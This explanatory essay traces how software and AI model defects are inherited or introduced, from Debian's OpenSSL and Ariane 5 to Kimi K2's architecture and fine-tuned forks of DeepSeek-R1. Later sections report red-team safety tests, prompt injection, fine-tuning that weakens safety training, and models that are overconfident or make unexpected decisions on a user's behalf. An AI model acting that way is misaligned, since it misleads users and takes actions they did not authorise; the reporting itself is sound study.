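The Debian Wiki dates the first weak keys to 17 September 2006. Debian announced the flaw just under 20 months later, on 13 May 2008, in Weimer (2008), *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, which credits the discovery to Luciano Bello. Roeckx had closed Kettlewell's report as fixed on 14 May 2006. If the version with that fix already contained the damaging change, the flaw lasted almost exactly two years.

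Bello found the flaw by accident when he needed many prime numbers for another project and noticed that some came up more than once. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug (2024)* describes how its author came across the flaw nearly a year before the announcement but did not report it.

The process ID helped to hide the flaw. Cox argues that if the generator had produced the same key every time, somebody would probably have noticed much sooner. With 32,767 possibilities, a user who made two or three keys would almost certainly see different ones. Each stream of numbers also looked random on its own, so the generator would have passed ordinary statistical tests.

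Correcting the software did not fix existing keys, so users had to replace any weak ones, including those they had copied to computers without Debian. Using a sound key of the type called DSA on an affected computer could also reveal it. Yilek and colleagues checked more than 50,000 web servers daily and found 751 with weak keys. Almost six months after the announcement, 30% of the servers that had been vulnerable at the start of the survey still were. Some of the companies that vouch for websites' identities continued to certify weak keys. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) cites a 2013 count of 31,111 remote-login servers that still used weak keys, or 0.34% of those surveyed.

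### When to leave working code alone

In all three cases something had made the software look sounder than it was.

| | Therac-25 at Tyler | Ariane 5 | Debian's OpenSSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Inherited and latent | Inherited and latent | Introduced |
| What hid it | The Therac-20's protective circuits | Ariane 4's slower trajectory | Process IDs, which made most keys differ |
| First sign | A patient's injury | Loss of the rocket | Repeated prime numbers |
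| Time to find the cause | Three weeks after the first Tyler overdose | About six weeks after the flight | About 20 months after the first weak keys |

The Therac-25 combined copied software with redesigned hardware, so calling it a case of either copying or redesign oversimplifies it. AECL inherited the software fault, but the fault became deadly because AECL chose to leave out the protective circuits. Neither the copying nor the redesign alone would have caused the Tyler deaths.

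In both the Ariane 5 and Debian cases, the developers needed to know what the code did under the conditions in which it would run. Ariane's developers kept a function that did nothing useful in flight, and switching it off at lift-off would have saved the rocket. In Debian, Roeckx made the keys insecure by removing a line that seemed to do nothing useful. A general rule in favour of keeping or removing such code would have been wrong in one of the cases.

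Debian's change was also tiny, which fits the NASA finding that lightly edited code had far more errors than untouched code. Small changes can have large effects in AI models too. For example, a little fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

Leveson and Turner conclude from the Therac-25 that reusing software does not guarantee safety, and that rewriting it from scratch may often be safer. They do not test the second claim, and in the NASA study newly written code had far more errors than code reused unchanged. Their advice to rewrite makes most sense for a program like the Therac-25's, which was badly documented and hard to analyse. For a well-understood program, it might be enough to check its assumptions against the new conditions.

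### Tests that would have caught the faults

The missing test was simplest for Ariane 5. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that engineers would have exposed the fault by putting a guidance unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated signals for the new trajectory. The engineers had originally planned to include the real units in their simulations of the whole flight. In 1992 they replaced them with software models, partly because they considered the units fully tested and partly because the test signals would have been too imprecise. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought a less precise test would have been better than none.

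The Therac-25 would have been harder to test. AECL's quality assurance manager told customers that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. More hours of use might not have revealed the fault, because a tester had to make a particular correction within eight seconds to trigger it. Ed Miller, an FDA official, doubted that testing would find every fault that depends on such narrow timing, and he considered it essential to prevent catastrophic results when faults did occur.

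That is a reason to use hardware that works independently of the software. In June 1986, after the Tyler accidents, AECL proposed a circuit that would stop the beam after a single excessive pulse. It could have protected the Tyler patients even if nobody had found the race condition. After the 1987 accident, AECL also agreed to add an independent sensor for the turntable's position, which a consultant had recommended after the Hamilton accident in 1985. The sensor would probably have prevented the 1987 accident, but on its own it might not have helped at Tyler, where the turntable was in the correct position for electrons and the beam current was wrong.

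Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have found Debian's flaw. One candidate is to generate many keys and look for duplicates. If the process IDs are random, the chance of at least one duplicate among n keys is about

1 − e^(−n² / (2 × 32,767)),

which reaches one half at about 214 keys. But Linux normally assigns process IDs in order, so a tester who made 214 keys in a row on one computer would have seen no duplicates at all. The test would have worked only with keys from many computers, or from one computer after many restarts. A more direct test would hold the process ID constant, add different data to the pool each time and check that the output changed. It would have failed at once on Debian's version, but a programmer would have had to suspect this kind of fault to write it.

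### Records and questions

Better records might have stopped the Therac-25 accidents sooner, because a shared list of incidents would have shown each clinic that others had seen the same thing. A physicist in Marietta asked AECL in June 1985 whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam, and engineers told him three days later that it could not. When the Yakima clinic reported a suspicious burn in January 1986, AECL replied that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had investigated the Hamilton overdose the previous summer. The Yakima staff also had reason to trust the machine because AECL, which had blamed the Hamilton overdose on a switch fault it could not reproduce, claimed that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer.

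Ariane's engineers had recorded their decision to leave the variables unprotected, but among so many documents that outside reviewers were unlikely to find it. The program itself contained no explanation. The board wanted every critical device to come with a statement of its limits. A line giving the highest horizontal speed the software could handle would have given reviewers a reason to compare it with Ariane 5's trajectory.

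The developers could also have asked the partners who made the original decision, whereas Tupolev's team had no access to Boeing's designers. If they had asked what the alignment function was for after lift-off, they would have learned that it had no purpose on Ariane 5. AECL could have asked CGR what each interlock on the Therac-20 protected against. But CGR's engineers may not have known about the software fault either, because the fuses had kept it harmless. They could probably have given only a general warning against removing the interlocks.

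Roeckx did ask, and the answer misled him. He quoted the two lines without naming the functions that contained them, and the people who replied probably did not look them up. Möller may not have been approving a permanent change, since "if it helps with debugging" could refer to a temporary test version. Ben Laurie, another OpenSSL developer, later complained that Roeckx had used the wrong mailing list. Edge (2008), in *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*, points out that OpenSSL's website described that list as the place to discuss development, and that the documentation did not include the address Laurie preferred.

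Edge and Cox both think Roeckx should have sent the finished change to OpenSSL's developers and asked them to adopt it. The developers would then have had to decide whether to put the altered code into their own product, and would probably have examined it more carefully than a passing question on a mailing list. Cox adds that one of the original bug reports had already proposed a correct fix. Roeckx had rejected it because the warnings also appeared in other places, which led him to suspect the shared line of code that turned out to be essential.

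## Kimi K2: adopting the DeepSeek-V3 architecture

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 with almost the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had published seven months earlier. Moonshot made four fairly small changes to the architecture and trained its own weights on its own data. Its most serious technical problem came from a new training algorithm.

### Why Moonshot kept the design

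Shaowei Liu, an infrastructure engineer who worked on K2, explained the decision in a Chinese post that is available in machine translation. Before training, Moonshot ran many experiments on alternative architectures. None beat DeepSeek-V3, and the best only tied with it. The team saw no point in choosing an inferior design just to be different. Engineers at NPO Energia had reasoned the same way about the shape of the American orbiter.

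Moonshot was already taking two risks, a new training algorithm called Muon and a much larger model. DeepSeek-V3's structure had proved itself at large scale, and Moonshot did not want to add a third untested variable. It also considered DeepSeek-V3's costs about the most it could afford. The engineers therefore kept the structure and changed only its numerical settings, looking for values that would improve the model without making it more expensive to run.

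Liu jokingly admits to being biased toward the model, and the post does not list the alternatives Moonshot tried. But the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) confirms the four changes and gives experimental results for the two largest.

### Experts and attention heads

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, attention gathers information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, most layers have many small feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one large one. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The experts need not correspond to subjects such as law or chemistry, because the router learns how to divide the work during training.

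DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each of these layers. The router picks eight for each token, and one more expert processes every token. The model therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). This reduces computation, but the computers still have to store all the weights. The router can also overload a few experts and leave others idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek added a correction to each expert's score that rises when the expert gets too little work and falls when it gets too much.

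An attention head compares the current token with earlier ones and takes most of its information from those that match best. Each layer has many heads working in parallel, so one might connect "she" to a name while another keeps track of an open bracket. The head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token i and another called a key for each earlier token j. It scores the match as

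q_i · k_j / √d,

where d is the length of the lists. Engineers call these scores attention logits. The head converts them into shares that add up to one. To avoid repeating work, a model normally stores the keys of all earlier tokens, along with the information it takes from them, in a memory called the cache. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version, a method called multi-head latent attention, and K2 does the same.

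### The four changes

Moonshot raised the number of experts from 256 to 384 but still used eight per token. In its small-scale experiments, adding experts lowered the model's prediction error without increasing the computation per token. A model with K2's ratio of total experts to experts used per token needed about 13% less training computation than one with DeepSeek-V3's ratio to reach the same error. The extra experts brought K2 to 1.04 trillion weights, 54% more than DeepSeek-V3.

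The second change halved the number of attention heads from 128 to 64. DeepSeek had chosen the larger number to make better use of its chips' memory bandwidth. But each head's computation grows with the square of the text's length, and Moonshot wanted K2 to work as an agent, which often has to read very long inputs. At 128,000 tokens, running K2 with 128 heads would have taken 83% more computation than with 64. Doubling the heads in test models lowered their prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2%, so Moonshot chose the smaller number. The high head count resembled a latent defect, since it added little computation on short texts but much more when people began to use models on long ones.

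The third change reduced the number of dense layers, which use ordinary feed-forward networks without experts. DeepSeek-V3 starts with three, and K2 has only one. Liu reports that Moonshot, like DeepSeek, found that the router distributed work unevenly in the first layer, but the later layers had no such problem. The uneven first layer is an example of a defect inherited with an architecture, because it reappeared in a network with entirely new weights.

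Finally, Moonshot removed expert grouping, in which the router chooses among groups of experts before it chooses individual ones. Grouping helps balance the work when several experts share a device. Moonshot planned to put at most one expert on each device and to balance the load by duplicating busy experts and moving them around. Removing the groups also gave the router more combinations of experts to choose from.

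### The memory trade

Adding experts raised the cost of running K2, while removing heads lowered it. When a model generates text, its chips must reread the weights from memory for each new token, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Liu compared K2 with DeepSeek-V3 on 128 devices, a number that evenly divides both models' expert counts, 384 and 256.

| Weights read by each device | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
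|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2 routed and 1 shared, about 7.5 GB | 3 routed and 1 shared, about 10 GB |
| Attention | about 10 GB | about 5 GB |
| Total | about 17.5 GB | about 15 GB |

Each expert consists of three 7,168-by-2,048 matrices, or about 44 million weights per layer. Over K2's 60 expert layers, that makes 2.6 billion weights. K2 has one more expert per device than DeepSeek-V3, so at one byte per weight each device reads roughly 2.5 GB more.

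The saving on attention is larger because every device holds a full copy of the attention weights, while the engineers spread the experts across the devices. Halving the heads removed about 5 billion attention weights, which saved the full 5 GB on each device. Each device therefore reads about 14% less data for K2 than for DeepSeek-V3, although K2 has 50% more weights.

The result depends on the number of devices. K2 has 128 more experts than DeepSeek-V3, which add about 320 GB. That is 2.5 GB per device across 128 devices, but 5 GB across 64, which cancels the saving on attention. With 32 devices, K2 would read about 5 GB more per device than DeepSeek-V3. Liu's calculation also leaves out communication between devices and assumes the chip model Moonshot uses. The post warns readers "don't copy-paste blindly."

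### What the new optimizer broke

Most developers train models with AdamW, an optimizer, which is the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Moonshot preferred Muon, which had produced better models from the same amount of text and computation. According to its *Kimi K2* announcement, the company had already used Muon to train Moonlight, a smaller model with an architecture similar to DeepSeek-V3's.

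When Moonshot scaled Muon up to a test model with 53 billion weights, the largest attention logits soon passed 1,000. That is far too high, since a logit lead of only 10 gives one token about 22,000 times the attention of another. Logits this large often cause sudden jumps in the error and can ruin a training run.

The *Kimi K2* report hypothesizes that this happens because Muon is more likely than AdamW to keep strengthening a direction in which the weights are already large. Muon's adjustments are equally strong in all directions, while AdamW's tend to be concentrated in a few. The logits depend on the query weights multiplied by the key weights, so when both grow, the logits grow faster than either.

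Neither of the usual remedies worked. One limits the logits after the model has computed them, but the query-key dot products can keep growing. The other rescales the queries and keys themselves, which did not suit latent attention because it never reconstructs the full keys when the model is in use. Muon had caused the fault, but the architecture Moonshot had copied ruled out this second remedy.

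Moonshot's engineers wrote a new one, QK-Clip, which acts on the weights. After each training step, it takes the largest logit S that each head has produced and compares it with a limit τ, which was 100 for K2. If S is larger, it calculates

γ = τ / S

and multiplies that head's query weights and key weights by √γ each. For example, if a head's largest logit is 400, then γ is 1/4. QK-Clip halves both sets of weights, and the same comparison would now give 100. One part of the key is common to all heads in latent attention, so the engineers left it alone and multiplied the matching part of the query by the full γ. That way, a correction to one head did not disturb the others.

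QK-Clip corrected 12.7% of the attention heads at least once during the first 70,000 steps of K2's training, and none after that. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any jumps in the error. It also trained two small models, one with a much stricter limit of 30 and one with no limit, and found almost no difference in quality. The evidence at full size is one successful run, because Moonshot did not train a K2 without QK-Clip for comparison.

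The exploding logits were a defect that Moonshot introduced, and it caught them in a test model before they could affect the final one. They came from a bad interaction between the two changes Moonshot had accepted, the optimizer and the larger size. DeepSeek had trained the original architecture without any irrecoverable loss spikes, so Moonshot's engineers had good reason to suspect Muon first. A new kind of attention would have given them another possible cause to investigate, which supports Liu's caution about a third variable.

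### Other developers with the same layout

The clearest other example of a model adopting the architecture is A.X K2, from the South Korean government's programme to develop AI within the country. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 61 layers, 256 experts with eight used per token, and latent attention, all as in DeepSeek-V3. So many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. But the developers also adopted Moonshot's correction to DeepSeek's design, choosing 64 attention heads based partly on Moonshot's findings, and added a gate that adjusts the output of each head.

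A Chinese survey, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), makes a looser claim of common design by placing DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 on the same main line of development. It also notes that the models differ in how they balance the experts' work and in whether they have a shared expert, so Qwen3 is related to DeepSeek-V3 but is not a copy of it.

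Moonshot kept K2's layout for about a year. K2.5, released in 2026, still had 61 layers, 384 experts and 64 heads, according to Lockwood. The later K2.7 Code had the same number of layers and experts, according to LabIndex's *Kimi K2.7 Code* page, which does not give a head count.

### Kimi Linear and the move to Kimi K3

Liu's finding that nothing beat DeepSeek-V3 applied only to the designs Moonshot had tried by then. In October 2025, three months after the K2 report, *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2025) described a Moonshot design that outperformed latent attention when both had the same training.

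The new design was meant to reduce the memory and time needed to process long texts. In ordinary attention, the cache grows with every token. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it as the model processes the text. A fixed memory cannot hold every detail of a long text, so the researchers combined KDA layers with layers of latent attention, which can still look up any earlier token. If three layers in four use KDA, only a quarter of the layers need a growing cache, which matches the reduction in cache size of up to 75% that Zhang and colleagues reported. At a million tokens, the model also generated text up to six times as fast.

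Kimi Linear was a small model, with 48 billion weights. In July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which uses the same approach and is 58 times as large. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Sebastian Raschka describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Weights used per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion | 104 billion |
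| Layers | 61 | 61 | 93 |
| Routed experts per layer | 256 | 384 | 896 |
| Routed experts used per token | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Attention | Latent | Latent | 69 KDA layers, 24 latent |

K3 has several other new parts. Its routed experts work on a compressed version of each token, half the usual width, which reduces traffic between devices. Raschka traces this idea to the model Nemotron 3 Ultra. Each layer can also draw selectively on earlier layers instead of receiving the sum of them all. This adds about 4% to training costs and improves the model slightly but consistently.

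Moonshot had been reluctant to add a third untested variable to K2. It changed far more in K3, but it had already tried the main change, KDA, in a smaller model. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announcement, routing and optimization became major challenges at the larger scale, with so many experts. The company replaced DeepSeek's gradual method of correcting the experts' scores with one that calculates the balance directly. It also adopted a function that limits how large values inside the experts can grow. The formula in *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running K3 efficiently, caps one factor at 4 and the other at 25, so their product cannot exceed 100.

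Leaving a widely used design also meant giving up some existing software. Services that run AI models save time by reusing their work on text that several requests share. The usual method did not suit KDA, so Moonshot had to write a new version for vLLM, a popular program for running models.

Moonshot AI estimates that K3 gained about 2.5 times as much as K2 from the same amount of training computation. This figure includes improvements to the data and training as well as the architecture, so it does not measure the effect of the new architecture alone.

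K3 kept some of DeepSeek's design. It uses latent attention in 24 layers, and its router still adds a correction to each expert's score. Moonshot adopted another DeepSeek design in K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on 4 November 2026. The model has the same 69 KDA layers as K3, but the other 24 use DeepSeek Sparse Attention. In these layers, a learned indexer picks up to 2,048 earlier positions for each token to attend to, whereas K3's latent layers attend to the whole text.

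### What defects an architecture can carry

The flaws that clearly came with DeepSeek-V3's architecture concern efficiency and stability. They include the compute-heavy attention heads, the uneven first layer and the difficulty of rescaling keys. Engineers can measure such flaws before release, often in small test models, and Moonshot found all three. A flaw in behaviour, such as a tendency to help with crimes, is harder to find and can harm people outside the company.

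Moonshot's own safety tests suggest that behaviour depends heavily on training. The testers attacked K2 and an updated DeepSeek-V3 with prompts in five areas, using five methods in each, and recorded how often each model responded safely. K2 did better in 13 of the 25 combinations, DeepSeek-V3 in eight, and they tied in four. Some gaps were large. When attackers kept rewriting requests for help with crimes, K2 passed 58% of the tests and DeepSeek-V3 only 21%. When attackers used the same method to seek private information, K2 passed 77% and DeepSeek-V3 100%. If architecture determined the results, two models with nearly the same architecture could hardly differ this much in both directions.

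The tests were small, with three to six prompts for each type of request and method, and the *Kimi K2* report acknowledges that human reviewers made some subjective judgements. Matching scores also don't necessarily mean there is a shared weakness in the architecture. Both models passed 64.71% of the tests in which an attacker gradually steered a conversation towards harmful content, but DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, passed 80%.

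When Moonshot explains its models' bad habits, it attributes them to training. K2 sometimes sounds more certain than it should, and the report suggests this is because the scoring rules used in training penalised phrases such as "I might be wrong". K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, which Moonshot attributes to the emphasis on long, difficult tasks in training. These explanations are plausible, but Moonshot has not tested them by training the same architecture without those rules or that emphasis.

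An architecture could still contribute to unsafe behaviour. One possible example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. A transformer receives its user's instructions and the attacker's text as one stream of tokens and has to learn to treat them differently. All four models that Moonshot tested failed some prompt-injection tests. But they are all transformers trained on large amounts of similar text, so we cannot use their results to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data.

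Changes to attention could also introduce a defect. In a text of a million tokens, K3.1 Pro's indexer selects at most 0.2% of the positions for each token. If it did not select a safety instruction near the beginning, those 24 layers could not attend to it directly at that step. The KDA layers might still retain the instruction, and the indexer could select it at the next step, so the risk may be small. Comparing K3.1 Pro with K3 would not show whether the change to attention caused a defect, because Moonshot also filtered the newer model's training data.

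A better experiment would train two architectures on the same data with the same method, then give both the same safety tests. Zhang and colleagues trained Kimi Linear and a latent-attention model this way, but the advantages they reported were in performance, memory and speed. Training and testing each design several times would show whether any difference in safety was larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

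## DeepSeek-R1 and other open models: modifying a trained network

Moonshot used DeepSeek's architecture but trained its own weights. In 2025 two American companies, Microsoft and the AI search company Perplexity, used both DeepSeek's architecture and its weights. Each fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1, a version of DeepSeek-V3 that reasons step by step before it answers, to discuss subjects that the Chinese government censors. Both modified models then answered almost every question on those subjects. But Perplexity's model got worse at a test of mathematics in Chinese, and a smaller version of it began refusing again after it was compressed.

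### Perplexity's R1 1776

When users asked about a censored subject, R1 usually refused or repeated the position of the Chinese Communist Party. According to the model card for *R1 1776*, Perplexity wanted to remove this censorship and keep R1's reasoning ability.

Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and Perplexity built a multilingual classifier that picked out 40,000 prompts about them. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that the team discarded prompts containing personal information and paired the rest with factual answers, including reasoning in R1's usual style. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* points out that Perplexity has not disclosed where the answers came from. If another AI model wrote them, R1 1776 may also have learned some of that model's behaviour.

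Perplexity tried about 1,000 sensitive prompts on both models and had people and AI models judge the answers. The original censored about 85% of its answers, while the fork censored none. Zero failures in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and the rate could be higher on other kinds of prompt. Microsoft later tested R1 1776 on 3,300 of its own prompts, and the model failed to answer 0.9% of them.

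The fork's scores on three of four standard tests were within a few tenths of a percentage point of the original's. On the fourth, a mathematics competition called AIME, the fork scored 79.8% and the original 80.96%. The competition has 30 problems, so the difference is about a third of one problem and could easily be chance.

Microsoft also found a flaw in R1 1776 that Perplexity's four tests had missed because none of them was in Chinese. In the model card for its competing model, *MAI-DS-R1*, Microsoft reported that R1 1776 had become significantly worse at a set of mathematical word problems in Chinese. Perplexity's modification appears to have introduced this defect. Training the model on Chinese political topics may have disturbed the way it reasons in Chinese, but nobody has shown that this was the cause.

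### Refusals that came back

Perplexity also made a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion weights. It was built from a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, so the censorship had already passed from one network to another through outputs alone. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested this version with each weight stored in 16 bits and again with 8 bits, which halves the memory needed.

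The 8-bit version refused to discuss ten groups of topics that the 16-bit version would discuss. When asked to explain the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit version described the protests, while the 8-bit version apologised and declined. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to the researchers that the company had evaluated the 16-bit version during development but was serving the 8-bit version to customers. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

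Rounding could explain why the old behaviour returned. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so compression rounds each weight to the nearest one available. Suppose the available values are 0.01 apart, and fine-tuning has moved a weight from 0.201 to 0.203. Both numbers round to 0.20, so the change disappears. If this happened to enough weights, the compressed fork would behave more like its parent. This explanation is unproven, but it fits the result better than random damage, which would be unlikely to restore one specific set of refusals.

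Perplexity's customers got a compressed model that behaved differently from the one the company had tested. Engineers usually think of compression as a way to save money, and few would call it a redesign.

### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft wanted its fork to answer questions on blocked topics and to give fewer harmful answers. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, who announced the model, describe about 350,000 training examples on blocked topics. The team collected keywords, turned them into questions, translated the questions into various languages, and drafted answers with Microsoft's models and R1. It added 110,000 examples from Tulu 3, an open training set, to teach the model when to decline a request.

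Microsoft's fork answered 99.3% of the company's 3,300 test prompts, which covered 11 languages, and R1 1776 answered 99.1%. Microsoft reports that its fork did 2.2 times as well as the original, which implies that R1 answered about 45%. That is far more than the roughly 15% in Perplexity's test, so the measured severity of the censorship depends a lot on the prompts and on what the judges count as an answer. An AI model also scored how well the answers addressed the questions. Microsoft's fork scored 1.3 times as high as R1 1776, whose answers were factual but often followed a template.

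Microsoft tested for harmful answers with 320 requests from HarmBench, a public test set. Its fork produced less than half as much harmful content as either R1 or R1 1776, in both its reasoning and its final answers.

Perplexity had not tried to change how R1 handled harmful requests, and its fork, R1 1776, kept some of R1's behavior. In examples that Microsoft published, R1 and R1 1776 both wrote a script for a romance scam, while MAI-DS-R1 declined and offered advice on avoiding one. Microsoft chose the examples, so they don't show how large the difference is overall.

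Microsoft acknowledges that R1's limitations remain in its fork, including security concerns. The fork may still invent facts or show R1's cultural biases, and its knowledge is no more recent than R1's. Training on 110,000 examples about declining requests may also have introduced a new flaw if it made the fork decline harmless ones. None of the three groups of tests on Microsoft's model card checks for this.

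A repaired fork helps only the people who use it. OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, has had no provider for MAI-DS-R1 since 12 December 2025, according to its *Microsoft AI* page. Developers can still download the weights and run the model themselves.

### A commercial product on someone else's weights

Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes a code editor, released a programming model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Others discovered the omission within days. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users who noticed references to Kimi, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger said, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog". Cursor had a commercial licence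 for Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks, a company that hosts models.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) identifies Kimi K2.5 as the base model. The engineers chose it after comparing how much candidates knew about programming, how well they predicted Cursor's own code and tracked a program's state, and how efficiently they ran. They trained it further on a large collection of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. On Cursor's own test, Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 44.2 for the company's previous model.

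The reinforcement learning introduced new defects. The model began to write long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use the command line for everything instead of its other tools. Cursor's engineers were watching for such changes and caught them during training, as Moonshot had caught its exploding attention scores. They adjusted the scoring to discourage these behaviors.

Cursor changed its base model far more than Perplexity or Microsoft did. According to eWeek, Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor. The Decoder reports the quarter as a share of pretraining only. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that the model's successor, Composer 2.5, released on 18 May 2026, started from the same Kimi weights and that Cursor's own training took 85% of its total computation. That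 figure fits better with eWeek's version. Cursor has not disclosed the data it used to train Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

Now that Kimi K2.5 has been disclosed as Composer's base, Composer's users know to check for any flaw found in Kimi K2.5. Before the disclosure they would have had no reason to, and outsiders would have found the connection hard to prove because Cursor sells access to Composer without publishing the weights.

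### Why a fine-tuned model stays close to its parent

Fine-tuning usually involves much less training than the original training. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, while Microsoft used about 460,000 examples for fine-tuning. If each example was 5,000 tokens long and the model went through the whole set three times, that would be 6.9 billion tokens, or about 0.05% of the original amount. Developers also tend to keep each adjustment small to preserve what the model learned earlier.

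Some developers add an explicit penalty for moving away. Cursor's reinforcement learning includes one, based on a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = average of log( q(x) / p(x) ) over outputs x from q.

In this kind of training, q(x) is normally the probability that the model currently gives to an output x, and p(x) is the probability that a reference copy of the model gives to it. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal for every output and grows as they diverge.

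A short calculation shows which behaviours a small change is likely to affect. Let L(θ) be the error on the fine-tuning examples, where θ stands for all the weights, and let B(θ) measure some other behaviour, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests. Each training step moves the weights by −η∇L, where η is a small number and ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest. The behaviour therefore changes by about

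ΔB ≈ −η (∇B · ∇L).

The product in brackets is close to zero when the two behaviours depend on the weights in unrelated ways, as many pairs probably do in a network with billions of weights. A training step that teaches the model about Tiananmen Square then has little effect on whether it will write a scam script. This is why traits that the training doesn't target, both wanted and unwanted, tend to persist.

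Refusing and complying are closely related, though, because they are opposite responses to similar requests. Fine-tuning examples mostly show a model doing what somebody asked, so training on them can push the model towards complying in general, even if every example is harmless. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) reviews studies that found this effect. It also reviews studies suggesting that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, which would make its effects easy to disturb.

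*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, and that developers have difficulty removing it afterward. A modified copy of a model can therefore lose the original's tendency to avoid a dangerous subject but keep its knowledge of that subject.

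The approximation holds only for small steps, and many small steps can add up to a large change. Composer 2 may differ from Kimi K2.5 much more than R1 1776 does from R1. A small change can also have a large effect on the behaviour it targets, much as deleting a line did in Debian's OpenSSL. Perplexity needed only 40,000 examples to cut R1's censorship rate from 85% to zero on the company's own test.

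### Flagged files and their descendants

Weaknesses in a base model often carry over to its forks. Counting how often this happens across thousands of models is hard, and the largest recent count covers a different kind of weakness from those in R1.

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) starts from 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged as vulnerable by January 2026. "Vulnerable" means that an automated scanner found something suspicious in the model's files. This could be code that runs when somebody opens the file, a hidden change to the network's structure, or an unsafe operation that runs when somebody uses the model. The label does not mean that the model gives harmful answers, and a model that does could pass the scan.

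| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged models | 16,977 | |
| Flagged models that declare a parent | 3,765 | 22.2% of flagged models |
| Flagged models whose parent is also flagged | 57 | 1.5% of those that declare one |
| Flagged models with at least one declared child | 136 | 0.8% of flagged models |
| Children of those 136 models | 419 | |
| Children that are also flagged | 43 | 10.3% of the children |

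Of the flagged models that declare a parent, 98.5% have an unflagged parent. Most of these flaws therefore seem to have arisen in the fork, unless the scanner missed them in the parent. A flaw in a file could plausibly arise this way, because whoever saves a fine-tuned model chooses its file format, and only an unsafe format can carry hidden code.

A flagged parent still seems to raise the risk. The database's scans had covered 1.4 million repositories by April 2025, so roughly 1.2% of models were flagged. The rate among children of flagged models was more than eight times as high. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ in other ways, such as the software their makers use.

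In one family, the researchers found 24 models descended from a popular text classifier whose file format can carry executable code. Only four had switched to a safer format, and the others kept the parent's. The database had not scanned most of the 24, and several of those it had scanned triggered warnings. The count of 43 flagged children therefore probably leaves out some that nobody has checked.

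The figures also do not quite agree. A flagged model with a flagged parent is by definition a flagged child, so the 57 and the 43 should be the same. The study's table lists the 57 under a total of 530 parents, so the 57 may count parents rather than models. The researchers looked up parents and children through Hugging Face's labels, and one of the searches may have missed some families.

These numbers show limited *recorded* inheritance, and the records cover only a small part of what people build. More than three quarters of the flagged models have no recorded parent. Some have none because their makers trained them from scratch, but others may have a parent that their makers didn't list. The study does not cover inherited behaviour such as R1's censorship, which a file scanner cannot detect.

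### How much safety do forks lose?

Han and Takahashi directly tested the behaviour of a much smaller group of models. They found about 2,700 derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face, narrowed the list with keywords and an AI judge, and chose a varied set by hand. They preferred well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones. In the main comparison, they gave 14 models questions from 15 public tests.

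Eight of the 14 were relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that can follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. On average they scored 4.9 points lower on safety. However, one of the eight was the earlier model that Meta turned into the Instruct model by training it to follow instructions, not a fork of the Instruct model. Removing it from the researchers' figures changes some of the averages considerably.

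| Average loss compared with the Instruct model, in points | All eight | Without the earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Answering harmless requests | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 9.5 | 9.0 |

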